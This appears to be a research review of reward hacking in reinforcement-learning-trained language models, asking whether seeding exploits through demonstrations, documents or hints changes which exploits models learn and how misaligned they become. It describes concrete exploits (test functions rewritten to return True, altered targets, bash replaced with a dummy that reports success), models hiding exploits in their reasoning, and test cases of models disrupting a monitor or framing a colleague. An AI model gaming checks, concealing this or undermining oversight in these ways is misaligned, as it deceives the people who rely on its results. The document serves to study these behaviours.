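A training environment may unintentionally reward steps toward an exploit. If the score is the share of tests passed, an exploit that fakes one test at a time raises the score with each test. Reading the checker's files may help with honest debugging, in which case training would make it more common before the model ever uses it to cheat. The exploit that swaps the checker's inputs for ones with known answers has no obvious partial version, so it brings no reward until the whole method works.

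A teacher model can also make a long sequence of actions common enough to reinforce, as Qiao and colleagues showed with honest household tasks in a text game. They trained Qwen3-4B for 40 training steps on a larger model's choices in situations Qwen3-4B had reached itself, then for 60 steps with GRPO. It completed 96.7% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 86.6% after 100 steps of GRPO alone and 53.5% after 100 steps of teaching alone. If the teacher demonstrated parts of an exploit, however, the exploit would be seeded rather than discovered unaided.

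The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the assumption that the steps are independent, which may be badly wrong. Suppose instead that a model looks for a flaw in 1% of rollouts and then completes each of the three steps half the time, and never completes any of them in other rollouts. Each step appears in 0.5% of all rollouts. Multiplying these rates gives one exploit in 8 million rollouts, but the true rate is one in 800. To estimate how rare a multi-step exploit is, researchers should therefore measure how often a model completes each step once it has completed the earlier ones.

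## Whether seeding only brings discovery forward

Seeding saves researchers a great deal of training time. According to the compression claim, it only raises the starting exploit rate, so a seeded run is equivalent to an unaided run with much less time spent before the model finds the exploit. If this is true, conclusions about seeded models also apply to models that find the exploit themselves.

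To see how the claim could fail, let u(t) be the exploit rate at step t of an unaided run, and s(t) the rate in a seeded run with the same model and settings. The claim is that for some fixed delay D,

s(t) = u(t + D)

The seeded run should then resemble a later stretch of the unaided one, with the same exploits and final rate. The starting rates should also determine D, because takeover time is roughly proportional to 1/p. If we scale from Qwen3-4B's result with run_tests(), a model that starts at 0.01% would need about 810 steps and one that starts at 1% would need about 8, so seeding would save about 800 steps.

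The claim is false if the seeded model settles on an exploit that the unaided model doesn't use, or if the two runs level off at different exploit rates. It is also false if the unaided run would never find the exploit, for example because training makes an already rare action rarer. This last case is hard to confirm, because a longer run might have found the exploit.

The best evidence that seeding only brings discovery forward comes from Prime Intellect's planted keywords, where use of rare words rose much as use of common ones did, only later. But each of those runs rewarded a single word, so seeding could not have changed which exploit the model found. Most flawed rewards allow several exploits, and demonstrations usually contain only some of them. A weaker version of the claim is that seeding may change which exploit comes to dominate, but only by changing how often the model samples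 each one.

### A puzzle in two files

*Countdown-Code* is the most useful test so far because it includes models trained both with and without demonstrations. The model receives two short Python files. The first, solution.py, lists three or four numbers and a target, and leaves a blank for an arithmetic expression. The second, test.py, contains a function that checks whether the expression uses every number exactly once, contains only arithmetic, and equals the target.

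The model writes out its reasoning and then returns the solution and test files. The proxy reward is 1 whenever the returned solution passes the returned test. The true reward checks the expression against the original numbers and target. A model can therefore exploit the proxy reward by rewriting the test or changing the puzzle.

Neither exploit is well hidden. The prompt contains the whole test, a statement that the model will earn a reward only if the test passes, and a request for edited versions of both files. The model has much less to work out than with run_tests(), where it never sees the function it has to replace.

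### Eight models without demonstrations

Khalifa and colleagues first ran GRPO on eight models as their developers had released them. They made five passes through 4,000 puzzles, sampling eight rollouts per puzzle on each pass. With 32 puzzles per step, that is 625 steps and 160,000 rollouts per model. Most of the training reward was the proxy reward, and a small part was for correct formatting.

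Only two of the eight learned to exploit, while the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's solutions, 1.2% of which were exploits, and repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Model | Unaided | After demonstrations with 1.2% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Learned to exploit | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to exploit | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not | Over 96% at the end |
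| Qwen3-8B | Did not | Over 96% at the end |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not | Learned to exploit, more slowly |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not | Below 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not | Near zero |

Larger models weren't consistently more likely to find the exploit unaided. Among the general Qwen2.5 models, the one with three billion parameters exploited and the one with seven billion didn't. Among the coding versions, only the seven-billion model exploited. These are single runs, and chance can determine whether exploitation spreads during training, but a capability threshold for this exploit would have to differ between two closely related families. It seems more likely that all four models could have carried out the exploit but differed in how often they produced it by chance, or in how well they performed without it.

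The compression claim requires that the six honest models would have started exploiting with more training. We can estimate how rare their exploits must have been at the start for the runs to miss them. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that an even chance of take-off requires about 35 groups that contain a success of the rare kind. A run here had 20,000 groups of eight, so 35 groups corresponds to a starting rate of about 0.02%. This threshold is only a rough guide because it depends on the training settings. If the honest models started well below it, the sampling view predicts their failure to find the exploit, and several times as many steps might have changed the result. Khalifa and colleagues stopped after five passes.

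### What 187 exploits did

The 1.2% comes to about 187 exploits among 15,599 demonstrations. After this fine-tuning, all six models still exploited at a rate near zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate in five of them within about 100 steps, though it stayed modest in two.

The speed is loosely consistent with compression. A model that copied its demonstrations exactly would exploit in 1.2% of its outputs, or about three per training step, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from. If anything, the takeover was slow, since scaling again from Qwen3-4B and run_tests() predicts takeover in about seven steps from a starting rate of 1.2%. The models may have started out exploiting less often than the demonstrations did, and they were also solving many puzzles honestly, which weakens the training pressure toward exploiting. *SimHack* found that onset also depends on the rest of the training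 recipe, so this kind of scaling can't be expected to be accurate from one environment to another.

Fine-tuning on 15,599 worked solutions also teaches a model to solve puzzles, changes how it writes its reasoning, and trains it to return the files in the right format. Any of these could have made exploitation easier. Khalifa and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by removing all 187 exploits from the demonstrations and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried, but the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, so the exploits in the demonstrations made the difference for this model.

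In this clean control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is good at the puzzle and shows no sign of an exploit, which is roughly where a long unaided run would have taken it. The unaided model spends its early steps getting better at solving the puzzle honestly, so by the time it stumbled on an exploit, there would be fewer failures for the exploit to replace. A seeded model encounters the exploit while it still fails often. So even if both found the same exploit, the seeded run would not quite be equivalent to a later stretch of the unaided one.

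Llama-3.1-8B received the same demonstrations as the other models but hardly ever exploited the reward. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its architecture or original training data may be responsible. Another possibility is that it learned less from the 187 examples than the Qwen models did, and so began reinforcement learning with a lower exploit rate. In that case its result isn't evidence against compression, because seeding never raised the rate. If seeding did raise its rate as much as Qwen's and reinforcement learning still failed to amplify it, then a higher starting rate isn't enough to produce frequent exploitation. Sampling each fine-tuned model a few tens of thousands of times before reinforcement learning would distinguish these two cases.

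### Raising the dose

The small models responded weakly, which suggested that they might need more examples. Khalifa and colleagues therefore built three sets of 2,000 demonstrations, containing 5%, 10% and 20% exploits, and fine-tuned small models on each set before the usual reinforcement learning. Exploitation reliably appeared even at 5%.

That lowest dose had more effect than the original set, although it contained only 100 exploits compared with 187. The share of exploits, not the number, seems to matter, as one would expect if demonstrations work by setting how often the model samples an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this result with work by Souly and colleagues on deliberately poisoned training data, where a roughly constant number of bad examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. But the smaller set also contained about 13,500 fewer honest solutions, so the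 models had less practice at the puzzle, and more to gain from exploiting, than after the original fine-tuning. Comparisons among the three doses are cleaner because the total is the same and the number of honest examples only falls from 1,900 to 1,600.

Among those three, exploitation began earlier at higher doses, as compression predicts. Lyu and colleagues found a similar dependence on dose with the phrases they planted to fool a judge. Their core runs included 112 cases at each dose, counting each pattern in each run as one case. None took hold when the pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, 2 did at 1.2%, and 7 did at 4%. The trend just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because a pattern that takes hold crowds out the others in its run.

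However, an earlier start is weak support, because almost any theory of seeding predicts it. A model that had learned something entirely new from the demonstrations would also exploit sooner if it had seen more of them. The final rates are more informative, because if a higher dose only moves a run further along the same curve, runs at every dose should reach the same final rate.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the final exploit rate was near 0.8 at all three doses, so the dose affected when the model began to exploit but not how much it exploited in the end. In the two Qwen models, the final rates differed between doses, ranging from 0.19 to 0.52 in Qwen2.5-3B.

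A defender of compression could reply that the low-dose Qwen runs were merely late and would have caught up. The toy calculation from earlier makes this unlikely. With very large groups and no reward for honest attempts, the exploit rate p grows at a speed proportional to

[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Going from 1% to 19% then takes about five times as long as going from 19% to 52%. Because a takeover is slowest at the beginning, a run that was only late would probably still be near zero or already high when it stopped. It would be at 19% only if it happened to stop during the short rise in between.

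A better reply is that honest solving limits the exploit rate. Once a model solves a puzzle in most of its attempts, it gains little or nothing by exploiting that puzzle, so exploitation may level off at roughly the share of puzzles the model can't solve. Llama-3.2-3B may have been weak enough at arithmetic that exploiting increased reward on most puzzles whatever the dose. The Qwen models could have ended at different rates because honest solving and exploiting spread at the same time, and a higher dose made exploiting more common at the start. Frequency is still the cause in this explanation, but the models no longer follow a fixed curve, because the final rate depends on which behaviour became common first.

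Without any demonstrations, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached an exploit rate of about 60%, higher than the seeded Qwen2.5-3B reached at any dose. If seeding only brought discovery forward, the seeded run should not end with a lower exploit rate than the unaided one. The most likely explanation is again that 80% to 95% of the demonstrations were honest solutions, which made exploiting less necessary. Seeding by demonstration raises both the exploit rate and the honest success rate, and in this model the second effect may have been stronger. Researchers therefore can't assume that a seeded model exploits more than the same model would have without seeding.

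### Rewriting the test or changing the target

Seeded and unaided models also used different exploits. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that had seen the demonstrations always overwrote the test, whereas unaided models changed the numbers or the target in the puzzle file. They print one example of each, both from a puzzle where the goal is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10.

In the unaided example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tries three combinations, gets 29, 163 and 175, and writes that the puzzle may contain a mistake. It then submits 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 with the target changed from 57 to 175, but leaves the test unchanged.

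The seeded example comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After describing some failed attempts, it says that an exhaustive search of simple combinations has found nothing. To make sure it passes, it then replaces the body of the checking function with a line that always returns True and leaves the expression empty.

The puzzle does have a solution, since 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57, so either the claim of an exhaustive search was false or the search was poor.

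A model might change the target half by accident. It has to copy the line with the target into its answer anyway, and it has just worked out an expression that comes to 175, so it can write 175 in that line without understanding how the scoring works. Code that replaces the checking function is also easy to write, but the model has to think of the test as something it may change.

The seeded model didn't need to think of that, because its teacher had. Khalifa and colleagues describe o4-mini's exploits as changes to the checking code, including a hard-coded True, and that is what the seeded model produced. Its reasoning also has short titled passages that describe what "the user wants", apparently imitating the summaries of o4-mini's reasoning in the demonstrations. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why reinforcement learning would preserve such a habit. The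 researchers trained language models from scratch on known mixtures of data, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models consistently converged on one dominant style of output from their earlier training data. If seeding puts one form of exploit into a model's training data, reinforcement learning may simply amplify it.

The difference in exploits seems to contradict the strict compression claim. If a seeded run were simply a later stretch of an unaided run, its exploits should be changed targets, not rewritten tests.

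But the two printed examples differ in more than seeding. One model has three billion parameters, and the researchers updated all of them. The other has seven billion, and they trained it with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. In *Echo Chamber*, models of different sizes converged on different outputs after training on the same mixture, so size alone might have led one model to the target and the other to the test. We can't tell from these two examples which difference mattered.

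The general statement about unaided models is slightly better evidence than the examples. Only two models exploited the reward unaided, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is the same size as the seeded model and was also trained with LoRA. If it also changed the puzzle and left the test alone, size and training method can't explain the whole difference. But it still differs from the seeded model in being a coding model, and Khalifa and colleagues don't break down the exploits by model.

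### When frequency decides which exploit wins

Even if seeding did cause the switch from changed targets to rewritten tests, the weaker version of compression could still be true, because a change in how often each exploit appears is enough to change which one becomes dominant.

Lyu and colleagues showed this with the patterns that fool a judge. In one set of three runs, they kept the judge and the starting model's original training the same, and varied which patterns were common in the fine-tuning data. The pattern with the highest exposure came first each time, though it was not the same pattern in all three runs. The model had not acquired an ability in one run that it lacked in another, since it had seen all fourteen patterns in every run, in different proportions.

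In the same way, an unaided Qwen model might change the target in one rollout in a thousand and rewrite the test in one in a hundred thousand. Training would then amplify changing the target. If demonstrations raised test rewriting to one in a hundred, training would amplify that instead. Both runs would reinforce the more frequent exploit, but the seeded run would end with one that the unaided model hardly ever tried.

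Whether the unaided run would switch to the other exploit depends on how much reward each one earns. In the three two-pattern runs mentioned earlier where the second pattern replaced the first, the judge accepted the second more often. In a fourth run, the model stopped producing the higher-reward pattern before it could spread, and the first pattern remained dominant. So an early lead can be temporary or permanent, even with the same two patterns and the same judge.

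Rewriting the test probably earns more reward than changing the target. A function that always returns True passes whenever the code runs. A changed target passes only if the model uses each number exactly once and gets the sum right, and small models often fail to do both. By this reasoning, an unaided model that still occasionally rewrote the test should switch to doing so consistently in a long enough run, and the compression view would be right about the final exploit. If the model had stopped rewriting the test, it would keep changing the target.

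An exploit can also change form during an unaided run without any such competition between fixed patterns. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes small models that could earn the reward on coding problems by rewriting the tests. At first they rewrote tests in ways that didn't work. They then tried to solve the problems instead, mostly without success, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting tests with a different, more effective strategy. The researchers think that trying to solve the problems had taught the models something about what passes. Comparing a seeded model with an unaided one at an early step could therefore show different exploits even if the two would have matched later. A seeded model that starts with a working strategy also skips the stage in which the unaided one learns from failure.

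### The control that would isolate seeding

The missing experiment would train one model from four starting points with the same settings. The model would preferably be Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, because it finds exploits without seeding. The first starting point is the released model. The second is that model after training on clean demonstrations, which controls for what it learns from honest solutions. The third is the released model after training on demonstrations that rewrite the test, and the fourth uses the same number of demonstrations that change the target instead. Researchers would repeat each run several times and record the form of every exploit as well as the rate.

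Strict compression predicts that all runs that exploit will end with the same mixture of exploits at the same rate. If seeding instead sets the form, the third group will end by rewriting tests and the fourth by changing targets. The fourth group is more interesting because its demonstrations contain the exploit the model finds by itself. If those runs looked like the unaided runs with the beginning removed, compression would be correct for exploits the model already tends to find and wrong only where the demonstrations introduce something else.

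Some of the data for this may already exist. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the contaminated demonstrations and trained it with reinforcement learning on the puzzle, to see how it would behave on other programming problems. Since that model also finds exploits unaided, sorting its saved outputs by type of exploit would allow a comparison within one model, with almost no extra work.

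The nearest published substitute is a baseline in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which tries to prevent reward hacking by training a second model to tell human or demonstrated outputs from generated ones. For the baseline, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on o4-mini's solutions to the same puzzle, 10% of them exploits, and then ran GRPO on the proxy reward. After this seeding, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test, whereas it had changed the target when Khalifa and colleagues trained it without seeding.

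The rate was above 96% with no KL penalty and with two strengths of penalty. Damani and colleagues measured exploitation as the gap between the model's score on its own test and its score on the original test, and both scores used the model's own puzzle file. An output that changes the target passes both tests, so their measure counts it as a correct solution and would have missed most of what the unaided model did. But if more than 96% of outputs rewrote the test, fewer than 4% can have changed the target, so the figure still settles which form the exploit took.

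So the same model, on the same puzzle, appears to use one exploit when it finds its own and another after demonstrations. Model size can't explain this, but differences in training might. Damani and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts per step, compared with 256 for Khalifa and colleagues. Damani and colleagues also used one-sixth the learning rate, made one pass through 15,000 puzzles, and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The demonstrations are a more obvious reason than any of these differences for the model to prefer the test over the target.

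Training settings seem to strongly affect the final exploit rate. In one study, the model exploited in nearly all outputs after training on demonstrations with 10% exploits. In the other, which was nominally the same experiment, the seeded Qwen2.5-3B never got above 52%, whatever the share of exploits in its demonstrations. This difference is bigger than the gap within *Countdown-Code* between the unaided Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the seeded Qwen2.5-3B. Comparing one group's seeded models with another group's unaided ones therefore can't test the prediction about final rates.

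## Whether seeded and self-taught exploiters turn out differently

Two models can exploit the same flaw equally often and still differ in other ways. In the arithmetic puzzle, seeding seemed to change which exploit Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used. Seeding may also change what a model learns about itself. If a model was trained on thousands of articles about AI systems that tamper with tests, rewarding it for tampering might make it act like those systems in other respects too. This is probably less likely for a model that overwrites a test function by accident, because less in its training links that act to other behavior.

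If this is right, seeded exploiters should show more emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad behaviour. Much of the concern comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained models on coding environments from its own production training. According to Golechha and colleagues and to Yudelson and Ivanov, those models learned about exploits from synthetic documents or from the prompt, then learned to use them. The models then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Because Anthropic seeded these models, the result doesn't show whether a model that found the same exploits by itself would also misbehave in unrelated tests.

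### Hints, documents and both

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish the whole training process, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks were programming-contest problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves only about 5% of the time.

In the first set of runs, the models received hints and a request not to exploit. All four learned to exploit anyway, at most of the KL penalty strengths the researchers tried. Detailed descriptions in English worked more consistently than code or subtle hints.

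In the second set, the models received no hints but had been trained on the synthetic documents and then briefly instruction-tuned. Both Olmo models learned to exploit, and neither GPT-OSS model did. In the third set, a configuration error gave the document-trained models the hints as well, and all four learned to exploit.

When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But without hints, the document-trained models used the exploits extremely rarely in the coding environment, and most needed encouragement to do so more often. The researchers conclude that the documents taught the models about the exploits but gave them little inclination to use them. EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen3-32B similarly exploited fairly often on request but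 seldom otherwise.

The GPT-OSS failures are harder to explain. When the prompt described the exploits, training on documents made the GPT-OSS models use them more than the original versions did, but made no general difference to the Olmo models. So the documents affected GPT-OSS somewhat, but not enough for the models to start exploiting without hints. One possible reason is that the Olmo models were trained on the documents before any assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through all of OpenAI's assistant training. That earlier training may have made unprompted exploits too rare to be sampled during a run.

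Documents alone weren't enough even for the Olmo models. The researchers also had to sample more rollouts per problem than in the hinted runs and raise the upper clipping limit. Both changes help most when an exploit is rare, so exploits were evidently rarer with documents than with hints.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by researchers mostly at Meta, tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and documents alone were enough for all four. It used the same three exploits and ran GRPO for 500 steps. It too sampled more after documents, with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16.

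Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 3 12B were also trained with one stage left out at a time. Without either the documents or reinforcement learning, the models rarely wrote a program that passed even the flawed tests. Within this budget, then, the models needed the documents to find the exploits during reinforcement learning, and earned hardly any reward without them. The problems were so hard that GRPO also had few honest successes to reinforce.

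### Uneven misalignment in the seeded models

Golechha and colleagues started from six of Anthropic's misalignment tests. They dropped one that penalised models for saying they have no goals, and another that requires decoding a cipher, which most open models fail to do. They also replaced the graders, which had counted garbled or confused answers as misaligned.

Most of the misalignment appeared in two of the remaining tests. In one, the model learns that its company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and has information it could use to stop the installation. In the other, the model is an assistant at a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model has a chance to frame someone.

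| Model and seeding | Average misalignment | Disrupts the monitor | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, hints | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, hints | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |

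None of the runs in the table had a KL penalty. Each average is the sum of the four remaining test scores divided by six, so the two dropped tests apparently count as zero. Over the four tests alone, the first Olmo 7B document run would average 19%.

For Olmo 7B, documents led to two or three times as much misalignment as hints. If anything, the table understates the difference, because its hinted rows come from a list of the most misaligned hinted runs, while its document rows include every run that learned to exploit. But most of the difference comes from the test about framing a colleague, on which two runs of the same model scored 65% and 39%. Olmo 32B showed no difference, and one hinted run in a separate comparison of prompts averaged 8.6%, more than either document run.

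Some of this misalignment does not come from learning to exploit. When the researchers trained the models in the same environments with the exploits disabled, Olmo 7B still became more misaligned, so the effect of exploiting is less certain for that model. The increase over this control was clearer for Olmo 32B. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the documents also raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found in its own models.

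Olmo may not be very prone to emergent misalignment in the first place. Fine-tuning on insecure code is an established way to produce it, but doing so raised Olmo 32B's average by only about 4 percentage points.

The KL penalty further complicates the comparison. With a stronger penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to exploit, but its written reasoning often still described an honest solution, and it showed less misalignment. Later runs with other random seeds and with Qwen2.5-32B also produced this mismatch between reasoning and code. The drop in misalignment seems less general, since Olmo 7B with hints averaged 4.3% misalignment with the penalty and 4.0% without it.

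### Exploiters that nobody seeded

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without documents or hints. They used varied software tasks, including some they had designed, and a curriculum that changed the mix of tasks as the models mastered some of them. They did not apply a KL penalty.

Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. Over the course of training, they overwrote test files, read and returned the expected outputs, replaced standard Python modules with their own, and computed answers before a timer started. One environment contained many tests that a model couldn't overwrite or answer with fixed outputs. The researchers expected evading them to require real reasoning about each problem. Instead, GPT-OSS-120B replaced bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success.

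The trained models also exploited more in unfamiliar environments. In one, the researchers tested whether a model would speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was allowed, but the model mostly did long calculations in advance and reused the results.

But the two models showed almost no wider misalignment. They scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training. Automated audits, in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour, found little or no change.

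Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause misalignment deliberately. They took a model that already exploited and trained it for about 50 more steps with a prompt that called exploiting unsafe and completely unacceptable. They hoped that a model rewarded for defying such a prompt would start to defy other norms. The reward dipped while the model briefly obeyed, then recovered. The misalignment scores hardly changed, and the model never mentioned the prompt in its reasoning.

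*It's Just a Small Weapon* reports a similar result for GPT-OSS-20B, trained on some of the same environments. The model's exploit rate on impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Egregious emergent misalignment stayed near zero, though the model took harmful actions slightly more often in a test where it acted as an agent.

#### Discovery in models of different sizes

Yudelson and Ivanov contrast their experience with Anthropic's reported difficulty in getting Claude to find exploits without documents or hints. If small size were the only obstacle, Claude should have found exploits at least as easily as GPT-OSS-120B did. Kimi K2.5 is further evidence against size as the only cause, because it is much larger than GPT-OSS-120B but had a weaker initial tendency to exploit and found no exploits in one group of software tasks.

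Both cases are imperfect evidence. The report about Claude is second-hand, and Anthropic's environments may have offered fewer easy exploits than a collection built to contain them. Yudelson and Ivanov had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi. Still, both models can surely write a program that exits before the tests run, so their inclinations or the environments must explain at least part of why they didn't exploit more readily.

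### What else differs between the two studies

The seeded models showed some misalignment and the unseeded ones showed almost none. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish that seeding causes misalignment.

| | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 |
| Seeding | Hints, documents or both | None |
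| Tasks | Programming-contest problems | Varied software tasks |
| Exploits | Three, easy to memorise | Many, some specific to a task |
| KL penalty | None with documents, none to 0.02 with hints | None |
| Wider misalignment | Uneven | Almost none |

The choice of model alone could account for much of the difference. The Olmo models had not been through reinforcement learning before these experiments, while GPT-OSS and Kimi had. *From Rebound to Remedy* avoids models that have already had reinforcement learning because it could interact with new exploits or hide how they develop. Earlier training may also have included safety training that separates exploiting from other bad behaviour.

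GPT-OSS-120B is the only model trained in both studies. Hints made it exploit but raised its misalignment very little. Documents and hints together also made it exploit, and its misalignment was significantly lower than in the comparison models. It also exploited without any seeding, and its misalignment stayed around zero. So for this model, the seeded and self-taught exploiters look much the same, and the contrast between the studies comes mostly from Olmo.

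The GPT-OSS-120B comparison isn't perfect either, because the tasks, exploits and graders differed. The GPT-OSS models also never learned to exploit from documents alone, so the comparison can't show how documents alone would affect a GPT-OSS exploiter.

### Documents and hints in the same model

Jose and Stastny provide a better-controlled comparison. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. The prompt included hints about these exploits in every run. In four runs, the model had also trained on the documents that present reward hacking as useful and acceptable, and in five it had not.

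The documents seemed to work at first. The model described reward hacking positively, even when challenged, and judged its own exploits more favourably. If the documents had instilled this view deeply enough, learning to exploit should have had little effect on the rest of its behaviour.

The document-trained exploiters were more misaligned. On a score averaging ten measures, the document runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the runs with hints alone scored 0.25 to 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and this division gives the largest difference, so the chance of such a result if documents had no effect is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. The document runs also scored higher on each of the ten measures.

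The documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, mainly on the test about the monitor, so one could object that the exploits had nothing to do with it. But when Jose and Stastny left out that test, the initial effect was much smaller and the difference between the two kinds of exploiter remained.

Another objection is that the document-trained models started exploiting earlier and so got more training on exploits. The researchers reply that both kinds of model ended with exploit rates near 100%. Once every rollout in a group exploits successfully, GRPO hardly changes the model, so each run gets roughly the same amount of training on exploits no matter when it starts exploiting. Misalignment in the document-trained models also stayed flat after that point.

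A second experiment gives the most direct evidence that documents can change what a model learns from exploiting. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to answer moral questions with consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results. Neither the documents alone nor training on exploits alone made much difference to the model's moral reasoning, but with both, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. The exploits and the training on them were the same with and without the documents, so what the model had read about reward hackers changed how it generalised from them.

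This counts against the strict compression claim. But both sides of the main comparison had hints, so the comparison measures what documents add to a model already seeded in another way. It also covers only one fairly large model and one environment.

#### What models write about their exploits

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* compares documents and hints in smaller models, using their written reasoning instead of tests of misalignment. Another model judged whether the reasoning behind each exploit revealed it, left it out, or presented it as legitimate. These are the shares that left it out or presented it as legitimate:

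| Model | Neutral hints | Hints with a request not to exploit | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 99.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.3% | 100.0% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 11.4% | 100.0% |

The seeding method made a large difference in three of the models, but not in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B concealed all its exploits after documents and none after neutral hints, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was far more open after documents. The documents described exploits as misaligned, so hints that included a request not to exploit may be a fairer comparison. Compared with those hints, documents made both Qwen models more open and Gemma much less open.

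Some of this may be due to other differences between the document runs and the hinted runs. Only the document runs had a KL penalty, and a penalty of this kind made Olmo's reasoning less faithful. The two sets of runs also started from different versions of each model.

The same study has some evidence about how a model describes its own conduct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a prompt that said only dangerously misaligned AI systems would exploit. When later asked about someone else's program that exits before the tests run, the model still correctly called it a reward hack. But when asked about doing this itself, it more often said that exiting would prevent reward hacking. The model already tended to excuse its own exploits this way before training, and training strengthened the tendency.

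### Documents that only describe a tendency

The documents in these experiments mostly explain both how exploits work and what kind of model uses them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic report by Hu, Wright and colleagues, used documents that contained no demonstrations of exploits. One set said that Claude always exploits when it can and that Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable. The other said that Claude never exploits and that the environments are secure.

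The first set raised the exploit rate of the largest model from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. These exploits were mild, such as a product review that exaggerated a phone's features. A Haiku model changed in the same way. Some other models didn't respond to one of the two sets, and the smallest had trouble staying on task.

In a coding test that resembles the run_tests() environment, the model could see the grading code, with comments explaining that its own code could replace the test function. After the first set of documents and some simple training in answer format, the Haiku model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without documents. If takeover time is proportional to 1/p, this increase would shorten it by a factor of about 4.5. Documents that describe a model as exploiting, without showing how, can therefore lead to earlier discovery.

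More realistic training afterwards brought these attempts back to about zero and removed most of the increase in deception. But the models could still differ in ways their behaviour didn't show. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models to be helpful until all of them rarely reasoned about maximising reward, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded both exploits and honest answers. Every model exploited more, but those trained on text describing Claude as always exploiting reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

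This fits the idea that seeding affects what a model learns about itself, since these documents included claims about the model's character. But they also included false claims about its environment, and a model that believes its tests are weak has a reason to exploit them even if its view of itself hasn't changed.

Ordinary training text contains claims about AI systems too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. A model that finds an exploit on its own may therefore already associate exploiting with other bad behaviour, and the strength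 of that association may depend on its original training text.

### Competing explanations

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents may prepare a model for emergent misalignment by giving it a concept of reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Without the documents, a model may learn exploits only as useful techniques. Jose and Stastny explain their own result similarly, and think their documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break.

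Documents can't be necessary, however, because hints alone led to misalignment in Anthropic's study, in some of the Olmo runs, and in Llama 3.3 70B. The explanation could still hold if hints have the same effect as documents, since they also name and describe reward hacking. But then the prompt that called exploiting unacceptable should have had some effect on Yudelson and Ivanov's model, and it didn't. That test was weak, because the model already exploited most of the time and had little left to learn from the reward.

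The way a prompt presents exploits affects alignment in at least one model. When Jose and Stastny told Llama 3.3 70B during training that exploiting was acceptable, it learned to exploit but was about as well aligned as models that never learned to. Anthropic reported the same effect. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in Olmo 7B, where such prompts were associated with some of the highest misalignment scores.

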